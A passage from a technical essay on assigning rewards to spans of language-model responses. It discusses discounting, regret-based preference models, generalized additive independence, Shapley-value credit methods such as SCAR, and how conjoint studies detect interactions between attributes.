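The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent uses the same calculation the next day, it will put off work again and end up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that this problem is general. When objectives have different discount factors, a weighted sum of them can't always be written in the reward-plus-discount form while keeping the agent's plans consistent over time. He solves this by letting the weights depend on history. After one day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while another day of play is worth 2.68, so the agent sticks to its plan.

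A judge of text might care about lively writing mainly in the opening sentences and about accuracy throughout. No single discount factor fits both objectives. But if each objective has its own constant discount factor, the new weights depend only on how many spans have gone by, so a stand-alone reward that depends on position can represent this judge exactly. The rewards need to depend on what the earlier text says only if that changes how quickly an objective is discounted.

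### Adding a constant to every span

If all responses have n spans, adding a constant c to every span reward adds nc to every total, so comparisons between responses don't change. If lengths differ, the same addition favours longer responses when c is positive and shorter ones when c is negative.

For example, suppose one response has three sentences worth 2 each and another has five worth 1 each. The totals are 6 and 5, so under the Bradley–Terry model the shorter response wins 73 per cent of the time. If we add 1 to every sentence reward, the totals become 9 and 10, and the longer response wins 73 per cent of the time.

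Koopmans's theorem lets us add any constant c to u, because all programs are infinitely long and every total rises by the same amount, c/(1 − ρ). We can't do this with the rewards in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because the empty text has a utility of 0 and a span has a positive reward only if the judge prefers that span on its own to no text. If we instead treat every response as having the maximum number of slots and leave the unused ones empty, we can add a constant without changing the ranking, as long as we add it to the empty option too.

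Comparisons between fragments of equal length can't show where zero should be on the reward scale. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where an agent loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If we change −1 to +1, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. But if people choose between equally long fragments according to their summed rewards, both versions predict exactly the same choices. The paper reports that this problem caused very poor results in its own experiments.

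Taking the mean of the span rewards instead of the sum would avoid the problem, since a constant raises every mean equally. But a mean represents different preferences:

| Response | Sentence rewards | Sum | Mean | Sum minus 1.5 per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong sentence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two strong sentences | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Two strong and one weaker | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
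| Eight weak sentences | 1 each | 8 | 1 | −4 |

The sum ranks the eight weak sentences first. The mean ranks them last, but it gives one strong sentence the same score as two, and adding a useful but weaker sentence lowers the score. The last column is still a sum, but it subtracts 1.5 for every sentence, which ranks two strong sentences first. We can learn the right penalty per sentence only from judgments that compare responses of different lengths.

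No set of stand-alone rewards can reproduce the mean when lengths vary, because each sentence counts for less as the response gets longer. The mean also violates stationarity. One sentence worth 4 has a higher mean than three sentences worth 3 each, but if we put the same sentence worth 0 before both, the means become 2 and 2.25, and the order reverses.

A preference for a certain length doesn't always cause this difficulty. Suppose a judge adds up the sentences' values but also likes responses of about five sentences. We can add 1 to the reward at each of the first five positions and subtract 1 at each later position. The total adjustment is then highest at five sentences, and each reward still depends only on the sentence and its position.

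### How people judge sequences

Experiments on ordinary experiences suggest that people don't simply add up the value of each moment. In 1993, the economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people to choose between plans for three weekends. If they were eating at home on the third weekend, most people preferred to have a fancy French dinner on the second weekend rather than the first. If they were having a lobster dinner on the third weekend, a slight majority preferred the French dinner on the first. The third weekend was the same in both plans, so it shouldn't have affected the choice if people valued each weekend independently. People seem to like spreading good things out, and often prefer to save the best for last.

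In the same year, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people endured those 60 seconds and then 30 more while the water became slightly warmer, though still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, about two-thirds chose the longer one. If every painful second has a negative reward, the longer trial must have the lower total. Its mean could be higher, because the last 30 seconds hurt less than the first 60. Kahneman proposed that people chose it because they remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length.

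Neither experiment involved text. Readers can reread a response and may care about its length for practical reasons, so judgments of text may not follow the same pattern.

### Summed reward or regret?

People who compare fragments of a sequence may consider where each one leads, not only the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues model this with a quantity called regret. When each action has a predictable result, the regret of a fragment is

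V\*(start) − [sum of rewards + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would obtain from that point on. Regret is 0 if every decision was the best available, and positive otherwise.

For example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has less regret. Similarly, one half-finished answer might contain several polished sentences that lead to a wrong conclusion, while another opens by clumsily correcting a mistake in the question.

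Knox and colleagues tested both models using a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, lost a little for each move and gained a little for coins. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and explained the rewards as sums of money. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

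Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well, since regret typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57 per cent, and summed reward about 54 per cent.

The researchers also used the preferences to learn a reward function, and tested how well an agent would play following it. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to nearly perfect play more often than the summed-reward model. With several hundred or more, both did well. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than random play.

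Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change which model people followed in the same game. Showing people each path's summed reward or regret, or training them to calculate one of these, moved their choices towards that measure. In a new game, the training in summed reward still had an effect, but the training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired people. Even so, regret fitted untrained people's choices in the new game better than summed reward fitted the choices of people trained to calculate it.

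A simpler intervention, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", moved choices slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect in the original game. These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, except the one that displayed the measures, which had about 40. Still, they suggest that developers who ask people to compare unfinished responses should specify whether to judge the text so far or where it is heading.

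The two models still agree about complete responses to the same prompt, because V\*(start) is the same for both responses and V\*(end) is 0. They can differ only when people compare unfinished responses or passages that start from different points.

In a later paper, Knox and colleagues note that chatbot developers often train a reward model on single replies from longer conversations, treating each reply as if nothing followed it. If people chose replies for their rewards alone, this training method would ignore the rest of the conversation. If they chose according to regret, their judgments would already account for where each reply was likely to lead. For example, they could prefer a clarifying question because it makes a much better answer possible at the next turn.

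## What can be kept when independence holds only in part?

In the savings-account answer, the recommendation and the reason interact, but the warning adds 0.5 whatever the other two are. If we scored the whole answer as one unit because of that interaction, we would lose the warning's separate value. Economists and computer scientists have developed several ways to keep the score a sum as far as the preference allows.

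### Scoring overlapping groups of spans

We can merge the recommendation and the reason into one span because neither interacts with the warning. But suppose the judge finds a warning about changing interest rates more useful when the reason is that B pays more interest. The warning adds 1 after that reason, and still adds 0.5 after the reason that A charges no fees. The reason now interacts with both of its neighbours, so merging all the spans that interact would leave one span containing the whole answer. We can avoid this by letting the groups overlap:

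r(y) = f(recommendation, reason) + g(reason, warning)

Here f is the original table of four rewards, and g is 0 without the warning and 0.5 or 1 with it. The saving grows with the number of options. With ten options for each slot, there are 1,000 possible answers, but f and g need only 100 numbers each.

*Interdependence and Additivity in Multivariate, Unidimensional Expected Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1967) introduced sums of this kind. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gave the condition behind them its usual name, generalized additive independence. The condition requires the judge to be indifferent between two gambles over responses whenever each combination of options within each group has the same probability in both. If every group is a single span, this is ordinary additive independence. Larger groups make the condition weaker, because the gambles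 have to match in more ways before the judge must be indifferent.

In the example, suppose every answer gives the reason for B. The judge must then be indifferent between

- an even chance of "open A" with the warning or "open B" without it, and
- an even chance of "open A" without the warning or "open B" with it.

Both gambles have an average reward of 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can test the same thing with ordinary comparisons. With the reason unchanged, a response with the warning must beat the same response without it equally often, whichever recommendation they contain.

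Bacchus and Grove prove that the condition is sufficient by treating each group as one large span. Some combinations of these large spans are impossible, since a group containing the reason for A can't appear with a group containing the reason for B, but Fishburn's theorem allows for incomplete sets of combinations.

They also show how to find the groups with a graph. Each span is a point, and a line joins two spans if the judge cares how their options are paired when everything else is fixed. In the example, lines join the recommendation to the reason and the reason to the warning. The groups are the largest sets of points in which every two points share a line. However, the graph can miss a simpler sum. If the recommendation and the warning also interact, lines join all three spans and the graph puts them in one group, even when three separate tables, one for each pair, would reproduce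 every reward.

*GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2004) describes a diner whose choices of starter and wine each depend on the main course, and whose choice of dessert doesn't depend on the other courses. This diner's preferences can be stored in three tables of utilities, one for starter and main course, one for main course and wine, and one for dessert. Gonzales and Perny think it is unreasonable in practice to ask people about groups of more than three parts, because the number of questions grows too quickly.

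The scores for overlapping groups are harder to interpret than stand-alone rewards. Braziunas and Boutilier, in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2005), point out that utility can "flow" from one group to another through a part they share. For example, we can add 3 to f and subtract 3 from g whenever the reason supports B. Every answer's total stays the same, but f now gives 4 to "open A" with the reason for B and 3 to "open A" with the reason for A, so the clashing pair looks better. We can safely compare two scores for a group only if the shared span is the same in both. For instance, with the reason for A, recommending A scores 3 more than recommending B in every version of f.

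One way to settle the scores is to choose a default option for each span. Writing s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the recommendation, reason and warning, and a superscript 0 for a default, Fishburn's formula gives

r(s₁, s₂, s₃) = r(s₁, s₂, s₃⁰) + r(s₁⁰, s₂, s₃) − r(s₁⁰, s₂, s₃⁰)

Let the defaults be "open A", the reason for A and no warning. The formula then correctly gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 for an answer that recommends B, gives the reason for B and adds the warning. Every term on the formula's right-hand side is the reward of a complete answer, so a judge can supply it.

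Braziunas and Boutilier reduce the work further. To score one group, they ask only about the parts in it and the parts that share another group with them. They prove that once those neighbouring parts are fixed, the rest of the outcome can't affect how strongly someone prefers one version of the group to another. They then use a few questions about whole outcomes to put the groups on a common scale. People could in principle judge short passages of a long response and still produce a valid total, but somebody would first have to find out which spans interact.

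### Main effects, pairs and higher orders

If we don't know which spans interact, we can allow for every interaction up to a certain size. Choose a reference response and describe other responses by how they differ from it. The main effect of a change is the difference it makes on its own. The pairwise term for two changes is whatever their main effects fail to explain:

r(both changed) − r(only the first changed) − r(only the second changed) + r(neither changed)

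In the original savings-account table, we can use "open A" with the reason for A as the reference, worth 3. Switching only the recommendation to B lowers the value to 0, a main effect of −3. Switching only the reason lowers it to 1, a main effect of −2. Making both changes gives 2, so the pairwise term is 2 − 0 − 1 + 3 = 4. The warning has a main effect of 0.5, and every other term is 0.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, relate the number of spans each term must cover to the number of spans that interact. Terms for single spans are enough if a given change to a span always makes the same difference. If the interaction between any two spans doesn't depend on the other spans, terms for pairs are enough, and so on for larger groups.

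For a response with ten spans and three options for each, we need these numbers, apart from a constant:

| Terms | Numbers added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 20 | 20 |
| Pairs | 180 | 200 |
| Groups of three | 960 | 1,160 |
| Groups of four | 3,360 | 4,520 |
| All larger groups | 54,528 | 59,048 |

Ten spans, each with two options besides the reference, give 20 main effects. There are 45 pairs of spans with four combinations of changes each, which adds 180 pairwise effects. A full expansion, which also includes interactions among three or more spans, has one fewer term than there are possible responses, so it saves nothing. If only neighbouring spans interact, 36 pairwise effects are enough, for a total of 56 terms.

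Pairs are therefore easy to include, but leaving out larger groups can give absurd results. Take the proof that is worth 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise, with the correct proof as the reference. Each mistake has a main effect of −1. A proof with two mistakes also has a reward of 0, so each pair of mistakes has a term of +1. For a proof with three mistakes, the reference reward, main effects and pair terms add up to 1 − 3 + 3 = 1, the same reward as for a correct proof. We could instead choose the terms to fit all proofs as closely as possible, but no sum of main effects and pair terms can fit them exactly.

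The main effects also depend on the reference, because which recommendation is better depends on the reason. We therefore can't infer from a main effect which account the judge favours unless we also know what the rest of the answer contained.

Grabisch and Labreuche found a case in which the terms are easier to interpret. In their example, a school compares students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages. It puts more weight on physics for students who are weak in mathematics, and more on languages for students who are strong in it. This violates preferential independence, even though a higher mark always helps. They prove that under that condition, if the reward needs only main effects and pairs, we can choose terms that are never negative and never fall when a mark rises. We could do the same for a response if improving any one span never made the whole worse. The savings-account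 answer doesn't qualify, because which reason is better depends on the recommendation.

### Giving each span a single credit

Reinforcement learning usually needs one number per span, not a table for each group. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among players, always provides such a number. It requires a value v(S) for every subset S of the spans, including the empty one. To calculate it, we add the spans one at a time, credit each with the change in v it causes, and average each span's credits over every possible order.

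If v is 0 for the empty subset, the credits add up to the value of the whole response. Two spans that always make the same difference get equal credit, and a span that never makes a difference gets none. If we add two value functions, each span's credits add too. The Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties.

Suppose that a response consists of an explanation and an example. Each is worth 1 alone, and together they are worth 6. If the explanation comes first, it gets 1 and the example gets 5. If the example comes first, it gets 1 and the explanation gets 5. Each therefore has an average credit of 3. Two quite different sets of values give the same result:

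| | Explanation alone | Example alone | Both | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| No interaction | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Substitutes | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Deleting the example would lower the response's value by 5 in the first row, 3 in the second and 1 in the third, but its credit is 3 in every row. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the spans involved, so we can't recover the interaction from the credits. With ten spans, the Shapley value reduces the values of 1,023 non-empty subsets to ten numbers.

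A span's credit also depends on the text after it, so we can calculate it only when the response is complete. The credit is therefore neither a stand-alone reward nor a context-conditioned one. As with any reward redistribution, the fact that the credits sum to the reward for the whole response is not evidence that the spans are independent.

### How SCAR calculates credits for text

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to train language models. The method splits each finished response into spans and uses an ordinary reward model to score versions with some spans missing. The remaining words stay in their original order, with blanks where spans were removed. The empty response is defined to have a value of 0. Each span's Shapley value becomes a reward at its last token, and Cao and colleagues argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged. In two of their three experiments,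 they gave 80 per cent of the reward this way and the remaining 20 per cent at the end of the response.

Twenty spans have more than a million subsets, so exact calculation is seldom practical. The researchers reduce the number of spans by using larger ones for longer texts. A span can be a single token in a very short response. In a medium-length response it is a grammatical phrase found by a parser, and in a long one it is a sentence.

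The method also approximates the Shapley value with the Owen value, a version for players who belong to groups. To calculate a phrase's credit, it tries different subsets of the phrases in that phrase's group but includes or omits every other group as a whole. The number of reward-model calls then grows with the square of the number of spans instead of exponentially.

The Owen value can differ from the Shapley value. Suppose three phrases are worth 1 together, and a response missing any of them is worth 0. The Shapley value gives each phrase a third. If two phrases belong to one group and the third to another, the Owen value gives each group a half, so the phrases get a quarter, a quarter and a half. Credit under the Owen value therefore depends partly on how the parser groups the phrases.

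In one example, the prompt "While some scenes were" led to a sentence that called the scenes disturbing but the story moving. "Moving" received +4.0 and "powerful" received +2.2, while most of the words in "disturbing to sit through" received negative credit. An earlier method, which divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, gave much of the credit to the final full stop and could not give negative credit.

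Cao and colleagues trained three language models with PPO. GPT-2 small continued film reviews for 16 to 24 tokens, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Pythia, with 1 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts, and a reward model of the same size scored the summaries. That reward model agreed with people's choices about 74 per cent of the time. OpenLLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, followed instructions in responses of up to 256 tokens, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The average rewards on test prompts, over five runs, were:

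| Task | All reward at the end | Reward split evenly over tokens | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Splitting the reward evenly did much worse than SCAR on all three tasks. If models learned faster merely because they received rewards more often, the even split should have worked about as well, so it seems to matter which parts of a response get the credit.

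Other language models also compared the final responses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, SCAR's summaries beat those of the model rewarded only at the end 61.2 per cent of the time, and those of the attention-based method 60.3 per cent of the time. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SCAR's responses to instructions won 56.3 and 54.9 per cent of the time against the same two methods. These gains are modest. If the summary rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 2.75 should mean winning about 94 per cent of the time. Much of the higher reward may therefore reflect features that the reward model scored highly and Gemini didn't.

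SCAR needs a lot of computation when the spans are small. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 hours on one GPU with single tokens as spans, but only 7 hours with phrases. Rewards rose similarly in both, although limited resources restricted the comparison to one run of each. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), which applies the Shapley value to training on several candidate answers, also notes that token-level rewards often require extra models or repeated sampling.

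### Does a score for a text with gaps mean anything?

The credits are only as meaningful as the scores for the incomplete texts. A sentiment classifier can probably give a sensible score to "powerful … moving story", but a reward model for summaries or advice is trained on complete responses. Rashid and colleagues proved that comparisons between complete responses don't determine such a model's scores for prefixes. The same problem applies to texts with spans missing from the middle.

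Suppose two reward models agree on all four savings-account answers that omit the warning, and both give 3 to "open A" with the reason for A. The first gives 2 to the recommendation alone and 1 to the reason alone, so the credits are 2 and 1. The second gives 0 to the recommendation alone and 2 to the reason alone, so the credits are 0.5 and 2.5. Comparing complete answers couldn't show which model is right, and a judge might not know how to rate a reason without the recommendation it supports.

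Deleting a span can also change the meaning of what remains. If we delete "not" from "The medicine is not safe", we get the opposite claim, so the credit for "not" measures the difference in reward between a warning and a false assurance. If we delete a verb, the reward model may give a lower score because the sentence is ungrammatical, and the verb then gets credit for making the sentence grammatical.

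Even the sign of a span's credit can be arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no preference. But if we still treat the empty response's score as 0, the credit for each span in a ten-span response rises by 1, so a credit of −0.5 becomes +0.5. Subtracting the empty response's actual score from all the others would solve this particular problem.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score partial texts meaningfully, and that the method may not suit a rule that checks only the final answer to a math problem. They didn't compare the scores for texts with gaps with people's judgments. Their training results show that the credits can be useful, but not that they measure what a span contributes to a person's preference.

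### Replacing spans instead of deleting them

Cao and colleagues suggest that a subset's value should ideally be the average reward when the language model fills in the missing text. The reward model would then score only complete texts. This takes more work because, as Zhang notes, comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise requires either rerunning the task or using a model of it.

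Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, took a similar approach to conversations in which a language model negotiates or tries to persuade someone. They keep a subset of the model's utterances with the partner's replies and let two language models continue the conversation to its end. The subset's value is the average score of two such continuations. They sample up to 200 subsets per conversation, estimate Shapley values from them, and train a reward model to predict these values. On hard social scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.18 out of 10 for achieving its goals, compared with 6.68 for an earlier method that asked a language model to assign credit directly. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the Shapley formula from that of simulating the rest of the conversation. The kept utterances may also refer to ones that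 were removed.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces actions instead of removing them. The method takes a finished sequence and draws new actions for some of its steps from a baseline policy, which in training is the learner's own policy. At the remaining steps, it keeps the original action if the learner is still in the original state and draws a new one otherwise. When both state and action match the original, it also reuses the original random outcome, so that luck doesn't affect the comparison. The value of a set of steps is the reward lost by replacing them.

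We can apply this to the simpler savings-account answer, where a fitting reason is worth 1, a clashing one is worth 0, and the model chooses at random. Suppose the model wrote "open A" with a fitting reason.

- If we replace only the reason, the average reward is 0.5, a loss of 0.5.
- If we replace only the recommendation, half the time the model chooses A again and the original reason stays. Otherwise it chooses B and has to write a new reason, which fits half the time. The average reward is 0.75, a loss of 0.25.
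- If we replace both, the average reward is 0.5, a loss of 0.5.

The Shapley value gives 0.125 to the recommendation and 0.375 to the reason, whereas the change in expected reward gave them 0 and 0.5. The model has to write a new reason after "open B" because changing one span changes the state for everything after it. Writing a new reason avoids gaps and incoherent combinations, but the credit then depends on how the model would continue as well as on the judge's preferences.

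Li, Lee and Bareinboim tested the method on small artificial tasks, not on language models. In one task, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss decides it. Without added noise, several existing methods did as well or better. When the researchers added substantial noise to the rewards, their method succeeded more often than all the others.

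Another task resembles the all-or-nothing proof. The learner gets the full reward only by choosing correctly at every step, but can take a smaller one by giving up at any point. Every learner started with one recorded success. Only the new method, combined with a way of replaying important sequences, still worked beyond ten steps. Even this combination got worse as the sequence grew, because random replacements almost always broke the sequence. It needed fewer attempts than the other methods, but not less total simulation.

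In a third task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the researchers compared its actions with random ones, nearly all the steps up to the door received similar credit. When they compared its actions with those of a policy that could already walk to the goal, the steps after the door received almost no credit. The agent's actions and the reward were the same in both cases.

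## How do conjoint studies detect interactions, and what have they found?

We can merge interacting spans, or score them in overlapping groups, only if we know which spans interact. Researchers who study preferences over products, health states and political candidates have long faced the same problem. In a conjoint study, they describe each option by a list of attributes, such as the price, brand and battery life of a phone, and vary all the attributes at once. People rate the resulting profiles or choose between them, and the researchers infer how much each attribute matters and whether its effect depends on the others.

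### Testing for a sum or assuming one

Conjoint studies take their name from conjoint measurement, Luce and Tukey's theory of when a ranking can be represented by adding up a score for each attribute. We could apply the theory directly by checking a person's ranking for violations of two conditions, independence and double cancellation. But people's rankings usually violate at least one of them, and the theory has no rule for how many violations to tolerate.

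Conjoint analysis, a commercial method that the marketing researchers Paul Green and V. Srinivasan named in 1978, usually assumes that an option's value is the sum of its attributes' values. The analyst assigns each level of each attribute a number, called a part-worth, so that the sums best fit a person's answers. A part-worth corresponds to a stand-alone span reward. If the sums fit well, they are a useful approximation, but the analyst hasn't tested whether the conditions for an additive representation hold.

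Many marketing studies couldn't detect even a large interaction. In one study of credit-card services, the researchers needed only 64 profiles, less than 0.04 per cent of the possible combinations, to estimate the average effect of every attribute, but 64 profiles are too few to separate all the interactions. Carson (1994) notes that a well-chosen set of profiles will usually allow estimates of the key interactions too, but the researcher has to guess beforehand which ones are key.

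### What an average effect can hide

In 2014, the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced a measure that doesn't require attributes to add up. Respondents see two profiles with randomly drawn attributes and choose one. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one level of an attribute replaces another, averaged over everything else in the two profiles. In symbols, it is

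AMCE = average over z of [P(ℓ, z) − P(ℓ₀, z)]

where ℓ is the new level, ℓ₀ is the old one, z stands for the profile's other attributes, and P is the probability that a respondent chooses the profile over a random rival. If the researcher draws the attributes independently, we can estimate the AMCE by subtracting one choice rate from another. As Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, explain, a simple linear regression also gives the right answer, even when attributes interact.

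The savings-account answers show how much the average can hide. Suppose we show the judge random pairs of the four answers without the warning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge chooses each answer this often:

| | Reason supports A | Reason supports B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | 76.6% | 40.5% |
| Recommends B | 23.4% | 59.5% |

Replacing the reason for A with the reason for B lowers the rate by 36 percentage points after "open A" and raises it by 36 after "open B". The AMCE of the reason is therefore zero. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 72 points, which political scientists call the average component interaction effect.

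The AMCE also depends on how often each level of the other attributes appears. If 90 per cent of the answers recommended A, the reason for A would have an AMCE of about 30 points over the reason for B, even though the judge's preferences would be the same. A span's average effect in a dataset also depends partly on the text that usually surrounds it.

### Products and health states

Marketing textbooks often give a rule of thumb for the size of interactions. In *Stated Choice Methods* (2000), Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and Joffre Swait attribute 70 to 90 per cent of explained variance to main effects, 5 to 15 per cent to interactions between pairs of attributes, and the rest to interactions among three or more. The variance a model explains may be much less than the total variation in people's choices.

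Additive models also tend to predict better than models with interactions. In a 1990 review, Green and Srinivasan concluded that adding interactions to a conjoint model often made its predictions worse. *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models* shows why this can happen even when the interactions are real. A more complex model has more parameters to estimate from the same answers, and the extra error can outweigh the benefit of having the right form. Better predictions from an additive model are therefore weak evidence that interactions are absent, especially if each person answered only a dozen questions. There is less reason to leave interactions out of a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

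Health economists have found interactions too large to ignore. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a questionnaire from McMaster University in Canada, describes a person's health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Its developers asked residents of Hamilton, Ontario, to value health states, partly through choices between gambles. They then fitted a version of Keeney's multiplicative formula:

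utility = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is 1 for normal function and lower for an impairment. Full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. The worst level of pain has a b of 0.55 and the worst level of walking 0.58, which gives the following utilities when everything else is normal:

| | No pain | Worst pain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Cannot walk | 0.42 | 0.07 |

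The pain lowers utility by 0.62 for someone who can walk and by 0.36 for someone who can't. If the two losses were additive, a person with both problems would have a utility of −0.19, worse than death. The discrepancy grows with the number of problems. In the published formula, the eight worst impairments reduce utility by a total of 4.84 when counted separately, but a person who has all eight at once loses only 1.36.

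To give every combination of attributes its own interaction, the developers would have needed values for 256 combinations of best and worst levels. The multiplicative form needs only one more number than a sum. Its predictions agreed well with the values that a separate group gave directly to 73 health states, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Adding 0.371 to the utility and taking logarithms removes this kind of interaction by turning the product into a sum. But health economists average these utilities over patients and years, so they need the utilities themselves and not just the ranking, as do developers who train a model on average reward.

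### Immigrants and political candidates

The best-studied political example is an experiment that Hainmueller and Hopkins ran in 2011 and 2012. About 1,400 American adults each saw five pairs of hypothetical immigrants and chose which immigrant in each pair they would prefer to admit. Nine attributes varied, including education, profession and country of origin, which gave over 1.4 million possible profiles. The AMCEs for Mexico and for European countries were similar, and the researchers saw little sign of a penalty for being Mexican.

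Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, tested whether an immigrant's origin, Mexico or Europe, affected people's choices in any way, including through interactions with other attributes. They repeatedly redrew the origin while leaving the choices and other attributes unchanged. After each redraw, they fitted a model with pairwise interactions and measured how much origin seemed to matter. If origin made no difference, the original data should look like the redrawn data.

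The original data gave a stronger signal than about 96 per cent of the redraws, for a p-value of 0.042. A test based on the AMCE gave a p-value of 0.27. The largest interactions were between country and education, and between country and earlier trips to the United States, which could include illegal entry. When Ham and colleagues left interactions out of the model, the p-value rose to 0.082, so interactions account for only part of the improvement over the AMCE-based test.

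They also re-analysed a study of candidates for Congress, in which the AMCE of the candidate's gender was close to zero. The AMCE test gave a p-value of about 0.9, and the new test gave about 0.03. The strongest interactions involved gender, the candidate's party, and either the respondent's own party or interest in politics. An AMCE-style test that allowed for an interaction between gender and party still gave a p-value of 0.40. These tests show that an attribute with an average effect near zero can still matter, but they don't measure how large the interactions are.

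*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) estimated effect sizes from the immigration data, using a model that sorts respondents into groups with similar preferences and estimates the effects separately for each group. Country of origin mattered a good deal in one group, which included at least about a third of the respondents, and much less for everyone else. Respondents in that group favored immigrants from Iraq least and tended to score higher on a measure of prejudice against Hispanic people.

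Within each group, however, the interactions between attributes were "quite small". This result isn't conclusive, because the model included only four pairs of attributes and its fitting method pulls weakly supported effects towards zero. It suggests, though, that differences between people mattered more than interactions within any one person's preferences. Practical advice from marketing is similar. Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio*, documentation for a commercial conjoint program, says most studies don't need interaction terms if the analyst estimates part-worths for each person separately.

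### Why a sum can predict well when the parts interact

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained why sums work well in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974). For tasks such as diagnosing patients and forecasting students' grades, they compared predictions by people, often experts, with weighted sums of the same information. Sums with random weights did at least as well as the people on average, as long as each weight had the right sign, and sums with equal weights did better still.

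One of their examples came from an experiment in which people judged the worth of ellipses that varied in three features. Each feature had a mark from 1 to 7, and the true worth of an ellipse with marks i, j and k was ij + jk + ik. Every term in the formula is a product of two marks, yet the sum i + j + k correlated 0.97 with the true worth, accounting for 94 per cent of its variance. This is because a higher mark always raised the worth, and a sum captures most of any such relationship.

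We can calculate the same share for the examples in earlier sections, supposing that every combination is equally common:

| Reward | Share of variance that a sum explains |
|---|---|
| Product of marks for explanation and example | 93% |
| Two-step proof, worthless unless both steps are correct | 67% |
| Recommendation and reason in the savings-account answer | 20% |

A sum approximates the product of marks well because improving either part always helps, but it approximates the savings-account answer poorly because which reason is better depends on the recommendation. Marketing attributes are mostly like the marks, since a lower price or a longer battery life is better for nearly any phone. Many spans are more like the reason, so we can't assume that the 70 to 90 per cent figure from marketing applies to text.

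Even if a sum of separate effects explains a very high share of the variance in reward, that is reassuring only for responses like those in the data. Suppose there are ten stylistic touches, such as a compliment, a joke or an emoji, and each has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a response. Each touch adds 1 to the reward, but every pair of touches in the same response subtracts 0.25, because the response starts to seem overdone. A sum with one effect per touch still explains 96 per cent of the variance, because few responses contain more than two touches.

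A developer who chose the response with the highest sum would pick one with all ten touches. The sum predicts a reward of 7.9, but the actual reward is 10 − 45 × 0.25 = −1.25, which is worse than having no touches. The best responses have four or five touches, but these are too rare to affect the fit much. Dawes and Corrigan's argument is about predicting ordinary cases, whereas an optimiser selects the highest-scoring combinations, however unusual they are.

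### Swapping a span in two contexts

We can adapt the conjoint method to spans by pairing two options for one span, a and b, with two versions of the rest of the response, c and d. Judges compare (a, c) with (b, c) in one set and (a, d) with (b, d) in another. If each span has a stand-alone reward, the shared context cancels, so judges should prefer a to b equally often in both sets.

Unlike an ordinary conjoint study, this test holds the context constant within each pair. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, discuss designs like this, in which some variables describe the setting and are the same for both options. Such a design can show whether the context changes the effect of choosing a over b, which is what we want to know. It can't show whether c is better than d, because no judge compares them.

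If judges prefer *a* to *b* 60 per cent of the time in one context and 70 per cent in the other, the spans interact, but the interaction may be removable. If they prefer *a* in one context and *b* in the other, the interaction is not removable.

### How many judgments the test needs

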